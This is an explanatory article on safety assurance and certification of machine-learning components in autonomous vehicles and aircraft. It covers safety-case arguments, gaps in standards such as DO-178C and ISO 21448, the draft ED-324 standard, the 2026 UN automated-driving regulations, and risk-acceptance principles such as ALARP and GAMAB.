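# Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomous systems

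## What a safety argument is and what learned systems change

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that aims to show a system is safe enough to use. Engineers who build reactors, airliners or infusion pumps can rarely prove that nothing will go wrong, so they state a claim about the system's safety, gather evidence, and explain why the evidence supports the claim. A regulator or an independent assessor then decides whether to accept the explanation. Developers of driverless cars and other autonomous systems need the same kind of argument, but for machines that choose their own actions and owe much of their behaviour to machine learning. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), attributes the difficulty of assuring these systems to their ability to respond to situations nobody programmed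 them for, which makes them useful but also makes their behaviour hard to predict.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident when the surroundings are unfavourable. Brakes that release by themselves are a hazard, though they may hurt nobody if the car is standing on level ground. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Exposure also matters, as Dstl points out, because a flaw in a handful of prototypes that run for a week is a smaller problem than the same flaw in thousands of vehicles that run for years. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safety measures, and the acceptance criterion is the stated maximum level of residual risk that counts as low enough.

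ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current edition of the international standard 15026-1, provides the common vocabulary for safety arguments. It defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, whether the system already meets it or is yet to. A claim here is a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property stays within stated limits, with a stated uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions. "The car is safe" does not meet this definition, but "For its first five years the car will stop from 50 km/h within 25 metres on dry asphalt, in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts" comes much closer.

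The assurance argument is the reasoning that links such a claim to its evidence and assumptions. The argument and all the evidence it relies on make up the safety case. ISO/IEC/IEEE require the argument to be valid, meaning that true premises would guarantee the conclusion, and the premises to be true. For a machine on a public road, validity is often easier to establish than the truth of the premises, because some premises are about the world and nobody can fully check them.

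Engineers often draw these arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British practitioners' body. Suppose engineers want to claim that a machine, System X, is acceptably safe in its factory. That claim is a *goal*, drawn as a rectangle at the top of the diagram. A *strategy* below it explains the reasoning, which is to deal with every hazard in turn. Each hazard gets a smaller goal, such as "no single component failure can cause hazard H1". A *solution* under that goal points to the evidence, here a fault tree, which diagrams the combinations of failures that would produce H1. An *assumption* attached to the strategy states that the engineers have identified all credible hazards.

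SCSC defines an assumption as a statement that the argument deliberately leaves unsupported. If the team has overlooked a hazard, the top claim can be false even if every fault tree in the file is correct. Drawing an argument in GSN lets a critical reader find the place to object, but it does not make the argument true. The field calls such an objection a defeater.

### The "4+1" principles

Standards for safety-critical software differ a good deal between aircraft, railways and cars. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), Hawkins, Habli and Kelly identified four principles that these standards share, plus a fifth that applies to the other four. All their examples come from conventional systems.

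Principle 1 is that engineers must define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to the system's hazards. For example, some infusion pumps had "key bounce", where the software read one keystroke as several, so an entry of 10 mL per hour could become 100. A useful requirement would specify this failure, because a general demand for correct software does little to prevent it.

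Principle 2 is that the intent of the requirements must survive as they become more detailed during design. On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The high-level requirement was sound: spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, must not deploy in the air. In simplified form, the software let the spoilers deploy only if each main landing gear carried over 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed the weight condition. The pilots had banked the aircraft for a crosswind and met a tailwind, so it touched down on one side, and the wheels on that side slid over the water without spinning up. Neither condition held, so the software blocked the spoilers and reversers, as its detailed requirements specified, and the crew could not override it. Two of the 70 people on board died.

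Principle 3, the familiar one, is that the software must satisfy its safety requirements. A probable cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander was a software error that shut down the descent engines too early. Testers had not adequately checked how the software handled brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

A design can meet every requirement and still behave hazardously in ways the requirements don't cover. Principle 4 is that engineers must identify and mitigate such behaviour. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a back-up. But a restart erased the record of the fault, so when the back-up also failed, the software went back to using the failed accelerometer.

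The last principle, numbered 4+1, is that confidence in the other four must be proportional to the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one, and their failures are sufficiently independent. The computerised system therefore contributes less to the risk, and its software needs less evidence than it would without the backup.

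Hawkins and colleagues found all five principles in the main standards, though often only implicitly. The analysis of hazards that emerge during software design received the least attention. Learned components make all five principles harder to satisfy, partly because their behaviour comes from training.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A programmer writes rules, whereas a machine-learning developer collects examples, typically inputs labelled with the right answer, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers. The developer then relies on the model to handle inputs that were not among the examples. Dstl describes the training data as a partial expression of the requirements. For instance, a few thousand labelled photographs take the place of a written rule about what a cat looks like. In conventional software, an engineer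 can trace a requirement from the system's purpose to a piece of code and test it there. That path is much less clear in a learned model, so the separate pieces of evidence connect less well.

The inputs are also hard to specify. An infusion rate is a number within a known range, but nobody can list every camera image that should count as showing a pedestrian. An image is a grid of pixels, and no property of a single pixel makes it part of a pedestrian. Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), treat "pedestrian" as an emergent concept, one that exists at a different level from the pixels.

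They express the safety of a learned model *M* as a contract:

for every input *i*: if *A(i)* holds, then *G(i, M(i))* holds.

*A* stands for the assumptions about the input and *G* for what the model guarantees in return, for example that it locates hazardous objects to within 20 cm. In driving, many of the assumptions describe the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, traffic and other conditions for which the makers intend the system. Written this way the contract allows no exceptions, and no realistic model can keep it, because some errors always remain after training. Burton and Herd therefore move to a probability:

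P( *G(i, M(i))* | *A(i)* ) ≥ *AC*

The guarantee must hold for at least the proportion of inputs that the acceptance criterion *AC* requires, counting only inputs that meet the assumptions and weighting each by how often it occurs in the ODD. The developer of a learned component therefore accepts from the start that the component will sometimes be wrong, and has to argue about how often that will happen.

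### Harm without a fault

When the model is wrong in this way, nothing in the car has broken. The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as hardware failures and software bugs, and assumes that the intended function is safe. Its companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), addresses the "safety of the intended functionality". Its central concept is the functional insufficiency, a gap in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm without a malfunction. A specification insufficiency is an omission in the description of what the system should do. A performance insufficiency occurs when the system falls short of that description, as when a model fails on unfamiliar inputs or gives very different answers to nearly identical ones. A triggering condition is the circumstance in the environment that turns either kind of insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

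*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a car that cannot correctly predict the behaviour of pedestrians hidden from its sensors. This functional insufficiency arises because the specification omitted hidden areas where people might be standing. The triggering condition is a person in such an area. If the area is empty, the car drives past without incident and its record does not show the flaw. Engineers start the repair in the specification by adding hidden areas to the car's model of the world and defining how it should drive near them. If the perception is learned, the training data must also contain labelled examples.

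ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as ordinary systematic faults. The Warsaw landing fits the pattern rather well, since the specification missed a case and a wet runway and tailwind triggered the failure. Functional insufficiencies are therefore older than machine learning, and learned systems differ in degree. At Warsaw an investigator could point to the two conditions that were wrong, whereas most of the specification for a pedestrian detector was never written down.

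### From a complicated street to a doubtful argument

The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what is written in its specification. Burton and Herd trace it to three causes: an environment too complex to predict, a system that is complex and interacts with other machines and people, and the handover of decisions from a human who understood the context to a machine that does not. For example, the developers of an automated car have to define a pedestrian, which a human driver never needs to do, and must decide whether the definition covers someone pushing a bicycle or a child in a cardboard costume.

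They then trace uncertainty in the safety argument to three sources: the environment, observation and the model. City traffic is difficult, perhaps impossible, to model completely, so developers cannot write down all the assumptions *A* or be sure that their data represent real streets. This results in specification insufficiency, which can grow as streets change and old assumptions stop being true. Observation adds uncertainty because sensors have noise, limited resolution and a limited field of view, and because datasets are samples that people sometimes label wrongly. Since the data also serve as a specification, a gap in the data is also a gap in what the model was supposed to learn. The model itself fits irrelevant noise if it is too flexible for its task and misses important relationships if it is too simple. Its confidence score may also differ from its actual chance of being correct.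 These problems lead to performance insufficiency.

All of this leads to assurance uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, and so of confidence, about whether the assurance argument is complete and valid. For a learned model, much of this uncertainty concerns the difference between the failure rate that developers measure and the rate that the public will experience. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in ordinary light and one in 20 in low sun. If low sun makes up 2% of the test images, the measured miss rate is about 0.2%. On a route where low sun makes up 20% of encounters, the same detector misses about 1.1%, more than five times as many. The measured rate was accurate for the test images, but nobody had examined the assumption that low sun would be equally rare on the route.

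Burton and Herd's account is theoretical. They apply it qualitatively to a pedestrian detector and do not measure how much each source contributes. They also cite earlier work in which Burton and others built a convincing safety argument for a simple learned function, where they could establish the relevant properties of the environment and the model with high certainty. This is evidence against blaming machine learning itself, and the difficulty seems to grow with the complexity of the task and its setting. Burton and Herd suggest that developers can reduce this complexity by restricting the conditions of use, or by simplifying the task so that the system detects every obstacle, human or not. Developers can also keep collecting evidence after deployment.

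In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a York paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) turn this kind of analysis into a proposal. They start from the gaps that keep AI-based systems from reaching the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems, and analyse what makes the arguments for AI-based systems uncertain. In the title, "effective" seems to mean that assurance closes those gaps, and "reflective" that it involves openly looking for uncertainty and unexamined assumptions in the assurance argument itself and trying to reduce them. They propose combining several extensions of conventional methods in a single framework, and claim only that it may go some way towards reducing the gaps. They did not study assurance teams at work, so it remains to be tested whether engineers who follow the approach catch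 more of their own mistakes.

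## Why conventional certification falls short, and what regulators now ask for

Engineers had a routine for getting safety-critical software approved long before cars used neural networks. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti want to close the gaps between what this routine delivers for conventional software and what anyone can currently deliver for AI.

### The conventional routine

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an independent assessor, that a product meets the applicable rules. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems across industry, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. A company can obtain a certificate of compliance with IEC 61508 itself (Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding safety engineering practice*), whereas the aviation standards are an accepted way of satisfying a regulator.

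Conventional certification starts with an integrity level, which sets how much rigour the software needs. In aviation this is the design assurance level (DAL), and it depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must exercise under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and every decision, with each condition shown to matter independently |
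| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
| E | None | No set amount |

IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) based on risk. A SIL 4 function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware, which breaks at random. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead lists development techniques for it and recommends them more strongly at higher levels. ISO 26262 has its own levels, A to D, which also consider whether the driver could still prevent the accident.

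The next step is to trace requirements to code and tests. If a medical pump must stop when there is air in the line, engineers might write a detailed requirement that the motor command goes to zero once the sensor has reported air for 50 milliseconds. They then link that requirement to specific lines of code and specific tests. The links run in both directions, so they reveal both requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement calls for.

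Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests ran. Code that never ran is a warning that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there.

The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the simplified logic of the Warsaw landing, the spoilers could deploy if the left and right gear both carried enough weight, or if the wheels were turning fast enough. Four tests are enough for these three conditions. Two of them put the weight on one side only, with slow wheels, and expect the spoilers to stay shut. These two tests roughly match the conditions of the accident, and the software would have passed them. Coverage cannot show that a requirement is right, but a tester would have had to write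 this case down, and a pilot reading the file could have objected to it.

Auditors then sample the records. They might trace one requirement to the code and its tests, or ask who reviewed a late change.

### Full coverage from a single photograph

A trained network also runs as a small amount of ordinary code. For each artificial neuron, the program multiplies the inputs by numbers learned in training, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A network that recognises pedestrians and one that recognises tumours can share every line of this code and differ only in their weights, which structural coverage does not measure.

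Any single image runs nearly all of a neural network's code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that one test case can produce 100% coverage. All three work for aerospace manufacturers that would like to certify such systems. Stricter measures, which require tests to produce both outcomes of each decision in the code, hardly help. Many networks use a function that outputs zero when the sum of a neuron's weighted inputs is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Thousands of neurons go through the same line of code, so a single photograph will almost certainly produce both outcomes.

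In conventional software, code that the tests never reach is a clue to behaviour that nobody considered. Coverage doesn't provide this clue for a neural network, because a single photograph taken at noon could give the detector in the earlier low-sun example perfect coverage without testing it in low sun.

### The gaps, principle by principle

The aviation industry has analysed where its own standards fall short. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation electronics in Europe, set up a joint committee on AI. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which EUROCAE publishes as ER-022, assesses whether existing standards for aircraft and ground systems are compatible with machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it concluded traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.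 The committee's concerns match the 4+1 principles fairly well.

Under Principle 1, requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards. A team should still write, for example, that a detector shall find every pedestrian within 50 metres. But the training data are also part of the specification, and gaps in them, such as a lack of images of wheelchair users or people in rain capes, are hard to find. A reviewer can't read through a million photographs and notice what is missing, as they could with a 200-page written specification. The committee therefore lists the completeness, correctness and representativeness of training data among its main concerns.

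Under Principle 2, the intent of a requirement must survive as the design becomes more detailed. Conventional certification assumes that people produce the design and other people can read it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the joint committee, describes how training breaks this assumption, because a machine produces the low-level design and engineers can't trace it to the functions they need. For example, nobody can point to the weights responsible for noticing a child behind a parked van, so a reviewer has nothing readable to check between the requirement and the finished behaviour.

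Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft, where the different hardware and software can change its outputs slightly. This later translation is easier to deal with because developers can give both versions the same inputs and compare the results. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers have to make this comparison within the wider software or system, because testing each piece separately will not show whether the converted model still matches the trained one.

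Testing whether software satisfies its requirements (Principle 3) relies on the assumption that software that works on the tested inputs will also work on similar ones. If a pump delivers 10 and 100 mL per hour correctly, it will probably deliver 50 correctly too, because the same code handles all three. This assumption is less reliable for a neural network, which can recognise a pedestrian in one photograph and miss the same person in a nearly identical one. Testers must instead rely on an error rate measured on a sample, and measuring rare failures requires very large samples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks applicants for "quantifiable generalization bounds", meaning a justified limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs. EASA set this objective before there was a settled method of meeting it, and has funded research into how applicants might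 produce such a bound.

Principle 4 concerns hazardous behaviour that the requirements don't cover. In a conventional design, engineers can trace the effect of a frozen sensor or a late message through the system, but they can't trace it through a neural network's weights in the same way. Definitions can also cause problems. In meetings with industry, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has described "unintended behavior" as the model's output when the input lies outside the ODD. If a team took this literally, it would treat a detector's failure to see pedestrians in low sun on an approved route as expected error, not unintended behaviour. Its search for unintended behaviour could then miss triggering conditions inside the ODD, where the car normally operates.

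The remaining principle, 4+1, is that confidence must be proportional to the software's contribution to risk. For conventional software, integrity levels do this by requiring more techniques as the risk rises. For neural networks, the industry has no agreed set of techniques that would justify DAL A or B. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Regulators have mostly responded by limiting the risk, since they don't know how to raise the confidence. EASA will at first accept learned components only below DAL A and B, and only if they were trained offline on labelled examples. The FAA wants to begin with narrow, less critical functions.

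The committee also raised a concern about the connections between learned and conventional parts. Conventional systems mostly exchange definite values, whereas a learned detector might report an obstacle with a score of 0.92. Somebody then has to decide how the braking system should respond to that score, and the safety analysis has to account for cases where the score is misleading.

### Which systems are harder to assure

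The existing process can accommodate at least some neural networks. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a compact neural network that suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot. Its developers chose this function as a trial because it was only at DAL D and the pilot always makes the decision. They gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, details of the training data and procedure, and test results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved paper. The FAA did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was a small part of a larger system.

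This is real progress, but we can probably infer little from it about pedestrian detection. The altitude problem already had a conventional algorithm, so the developers presumably had a reference answer for any combination of inputs, but no algorithm can supply the right answer for every street scene. A pilot also has time to reject a wrong altitude recommendation, whereas a driverless car may have only a second or two to act and no human to check its decision.

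EASA classifies AI systems by their degree of human control. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work in a team with one, and Level 3 systems are more autonomous. EASA's first guidance covered Levels 1 and 2, leaving Level 3 for later. The development assurance level (DAL) reflects the severity of a failure. Neither measures how open-ended the task is, which may matter at least as much if Burton and Herd are right about complexity. Two systems can have the same DAL and degree of human control, yet one can be far harder to assure because its developers can't list the situations it will encounter.

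### A standard that keeps moving

To fill the gaps, the joint committee has been writing a standard that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It keeps the existing standards for systems, software and hardware and adds a layer between them.

Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with the steps from requirements to code running down the left side and increasingly large tests running up the right. The draft joins two Vs into a W. In the first, developers specify and collect the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they implement the model on the aircraft's computers and test it as part of the system. The unit of approval is the "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models plus the processing of their inputs and outputs. The aim of the process is "learning assurance", or justified confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in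 a data-driven process.

The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and only up to DAL C. It leaves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to a later edition.

The publication date for ED-324 keeps slipping. In mid-2025, EUROCAE's target was 31 December 2025. By August 2025, the committee was aiming for June 2026 and working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. At the beginning of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The working group plans to publish supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning in mid-2027. Without a published standard, applicants must still agree on their methods with the authorities case by case. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning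 in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Publishing the standard may not resolve regulators' concerns. EASA has mainly worried about whether it will arrive in time for the agency's own rulemaking under the EU's AI Act. The FAA has a more basic objection, that the draft emphasises the development process over the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties of the model, such as expected error on new inputs, sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

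The FAA has a point. Process evidence works for conventional code partly because reviewers can check the output of each step against the step before. Training breaks that sequence, so a well-run process reveals less about the product. But measurements of the finished model are only as good as the test data, and the quality of that data depends on process, so an applicant will probably need both kinds of evidence. The committee's slides reach a similar conclusion in an odd way. They state that a deployed model is software and is therefore either correct or incorrect, and also that safety in machine learning is synonymous with performance at agreed thresholds. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model keeps its errors below a limit, as in Burton and Herd's probabilistic contract.

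### What the car standards add

Car makers have had more guidance. Under ISO 21448, developers search for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or narrowing the ODD. They reduce the unknown ones by searching for them with analysis, simulation and road tests, and continue until they can argue that the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion.

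Under DO-178C, testers know they have exercised enough code when they meet a coverage target. ISO 21448 has no equivalent, because nobody can calculate what percentage of the unknown scenarios a team has found. Instead, the team has to argue that it has searched enough, and an assessor has to decide whether the argument is convincing.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies similar thinking to the learned component. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but with less consensus behind it. ISO/PAS 8800 links the vehicle's safety requirements to requirements for the model and datasets, and it treats datasets as something engineers specify, verify and maintain. It also calls for an assurance argument about the AI component, with assurance work continuing during operation.

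A team could use ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to address low sun, for example. Under ISO 21448, the team might identify low sun as a triggering condition for missed pedestrians and estimate how often it occurs on the intended routes. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team could then require a minimum number of low-sun images in the training set and a separate collection in the test set, and check the labels in both, because glare in the images may well have caused labellers to miss pedestrians too. Neither document states how many misses are acceptable. ISO 26262 still applies to malfunctions, including those of the computer that runs the network.

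### Nobody tested the older standards either

Under IEC 61508, a conventional safety standard, engineers meet the objectives by meeting the requirements, and meet the requirements by following the recommended techniques. Osborne and colleagues argue that nobody knows whether this directly produces a safe design, because the committee derived all of it from expert judgement and not from an evaluation of empirical data. They leave open whether a design turns out safe because its engineers followed a standard or because they "cared enough to deliver it".

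EASA's guidance aims for confidence in AI equivalent to that provided by the conventional process. If nobody has measured what that process achieves, equivalence is a matter of judgement. The safety record of airliners doesn't show how much the software standard contributed, because airliners also benefited from trained crews, regular maintenance and a long tradition of investigating accidents.

Developers still need the older standards. A lack of proof that a practice works is not evidence that it fails, and it is easy to see how some of these practices help. Tracing catches forgotten requirements, and independent review catches errors that the author has stopped seeing. A learned system also contains a great deal of conventional software, and a bug in that software, such as one that swaps the left and right camera images, can make the system unsafe however good its pedestrian detector is.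 Regulators treat the older standards as a minimum. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap keeps the existing processes except where they are clearly inadequate, and the draft of ED-324 leaves the software and hardware standards unchanged.

Osborne and colleagues' criticism still weakens the argument that compliance with a new AI standard proves a system is safe because older standards have succeeded. Expert committees also write the new standards, but they have much less operating experience to draw on.

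### Two UN instruments and their dates

Road-vehicle regulators have moved towards asking manufacturers for an argument. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted two instruments on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose parties recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

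Their main demands are similar. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life, which auditors examine. It must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also present a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to the summary of the global instrument on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (*ADS*, 2026). After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report on their performance. The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. The Forum amended about 90 older regulations at the same time so that they can apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

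The draft regulation that the Forum's working party approved in January states the required level of safety in words rather than as a number. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

Press reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" after the vote, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, supports the later date for Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force the same day,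 about 30 January 2027. In early December 2026 it was therefore not yet in force and was still a draft under the treaty. UN News may have been referring to the notice, which went out about five weeks after the vote.

The global instrument has no comparable date. The Forum's vote establishes it and places it on a list of global regulations. Each party to the 1998 treaty is then expected to begin its own national process, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA adds that a country can adopt all or part of the text, or notify the Forum in writing that it cannot. The vote alone put no new obligation on manufacturers in the United States. In October 2026, NHTSA presented possible chapters for its own guidance on automated driving, including safety management systems and safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

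China's draft mandatory standard covers the core of the global text and adds a uniform set of test scenarios, Beijing Daily reported in *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). Uniform scenarios make it easier to compare manufacturers. They also give developers a fixed target, so a system that does well on the published scenarios may do worse on streets unlike any of them.

### What an authority must now judge

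The UN rules for car brakes are an example of the older style of vehicle regulation. In the basic test, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. Two laboratories that follow the procedure should get the same result, without having to judge the company that made the brakes. In March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group for the new instruments, told the Forum that these instruments rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety management system, the safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the report of that session.

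An authority must now decide whether the argument in a safety case holds. A safety case can omit a hazard or rest on a false assumption even when all its test results are genuine. To notice this, the assessor has to know enough about driving and learned systems to think of something the manufacturer did not. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft global regulation, describes rules built around the safety case rather than a single performance number, under which authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

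Even the comparison with a human driver requires judgement. Under draft guidance for the regulations, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer explains how it has interpreted "competent and careful", and no approach is presumed better than the others. One company might compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, and another might model how quickly an attentive driver would brake in a given situation. An authority could receive both and would have to decide whether each is demanding enough.

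Manufacturers rely on simulation because they can't stage thousands of near-collisions with real people, but the regulations require them to show that their test environments are credible. If a simulator makes glare too mild, the car will pass virtual tests that it would fail on the road. The assessor therefore has to evaluate the simulator as well as its results, for instance by asking where and under what conditions the manufacturer compared simulated camera images with real ones.

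Authorities also choose some of the tests. In confirmatory testing, an assessor uses the system description, safety concept and safety case to pick scenarios that check the manufacturer's claims. According to a proposed explanation of the rule on GlobalAutoRegs, these scenarios may lie within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For example, an assessor could test a car approved for light rain in steadily heavier rain, to see whether it detects that it has reached its limit. An assessor who only repeats scenarios from the manufacturer's file will learn much less. A few confirmatory tests can expose a false claim, but they can't establish a very low accident rate.

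Judgements are also harder to transfer between countries than measurements such as stopping distances. Under the 1958 treaty, an authority in one country can approve a vehicle and others then recognise the approval. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements would also apply to the authorities that recognise an approval, and the United Kingdom's representative answered that they would apply only to the authority granting it. This is reasonable because the recognising authority doesn't repeat the assessment, but it means that the quality of an approval depends on the first authority's skill, wherever the car drives. A manufacturer might also prefer to apply to an authority that asks easier questions.

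Common guidance should reduce such differences, but it was not finished when the Forum voted. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party was still reviewing a revised version in September 2026. In October, the European Commission was already circulating possible amendments to both instruments. These included a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once and more uniform audits of safety management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The list of matters needing further consideration included how to test whether a safety case is suitable.

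## What the safety claim must say

An assessor can't judge whether a safety case holds without knowing exactly what it claims. In their safety argument templates, written for Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) break a broad claim such as "the system is adequately safe" into narrower ones until evidence can directly support or refute each one. For a driverless car, this means deciding how much risk is acceptable and to whom, then how the car must behave, and eventually how often its pedestrian detector may miss someone.

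### One car, several verdicts

Engineers can estimate a car's risk by dividing its driving into scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. For each scenario *s* they multiply how often the car meets it, how likely a crash then is and how severe the crash would be. As *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains, they then add up the products over the whole ODD:

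risk = Σ exposure(*s*) × P(crash | *s*) × severity(*s*)

The result might be a number of deaths per billion kilometres. Somebody still has to decide what number is low enough. There are several principles for deciding this, most of them older than driverless cars, and they can lead to different conclusions. As an invented example, suppose a robotaxi service drives a billion kilometres a year and causes four deaths, where human drivers on the same routes would have caused five.

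The service has a positive risk balance because it causes less harm than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission recommended this test in 2017, and *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) says it is getting more attention than the older principles. The result depends on which human drivers the company compares the service with. The service fails if people driving new cars with automatic emergency braking would have caused only three deaths.

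GAMAB stands for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing system it is compared with. If the company's previous software caused only three deaths over the same distance, the new version fails GAMAB even though it is safer than human drivers.

Under ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", a company must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose an extra sensor on every car would prevent two of the four deaths for £1 million a year. At £500,000 per life, the company could hardly call the cost disproportionate, so the service fails ALARP until the company fits the sensor. The same cars have a positive risk balance, which is judged against human drivers, but fail ALARP, which compares them with the safer cars the company could have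 built.

MEM, "minimum endogenous mortality", limits the risk to an individual. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children between 5 and 15, which is about 2 in 10,000 a year according to the railway standard EN 50126. A new technical system should add very little to this rate, usually no more than 1 in 100,000 per person per year. If two of the four people who died were passengers, and the cars carry one passenger at a time, somebody who rides 10,000 km a year faces an annual risk of 2 in 100,000. The service therefore exceeds this limit, as most human drivers would.

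Many developers and regulators instead use a broader phrase, the "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines safety this way, and defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, uses the phrase as the top claim of its safety case and judges that claim by a set of criteria, only one of which is predicted collision risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found the same notion in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, and in the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles.

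The phrase is flexible enough to cover both the comparison with human drivers and the cheap sensor, so two assessors could use it and reach opposite verdicts on the invented service. A developer has to list the criteria before anyone can test the claim.

Applying the criteria also requires knowledge that developers may lack. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that ISO 26262 explains how to determine and control the risk from faults, but that researchers were still studying how to estimate the risk from functional insufficiencies. Records of human driving may not help much, because automated cars drive differently and may get into different kinds of trouble.

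### Who bears the risk

Average risk can fall while some people become less safe. Suppose the five people killed by human drivers would have been four car occupants and one pedestrian, whereas the robotaxis kill two passengers and two pedestrians. Total deaths fall from five to four, but pedestrian deaths double, and many pedestrians will never have used the service.

One remedy is to set a risk limit for each group. Junietz, Steininger and Winner applied the risks that people accept in other fields to road traffic, and concluded that the acceptable level depends on the group and on how many of the vehicles are automated. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* develops this approach for German cities. It separates society as a whole, users of automated vehicles, and other road users, subdivided by how they travel. It derives an acceptable risk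 for each group from accident figures and principles such as those used for railways. A limit for pedestrians would have exposed the problem in the invented robotaxi example, but it wouldn't settle whether pedestrians should accept any extra risk for the convenience of passengers.

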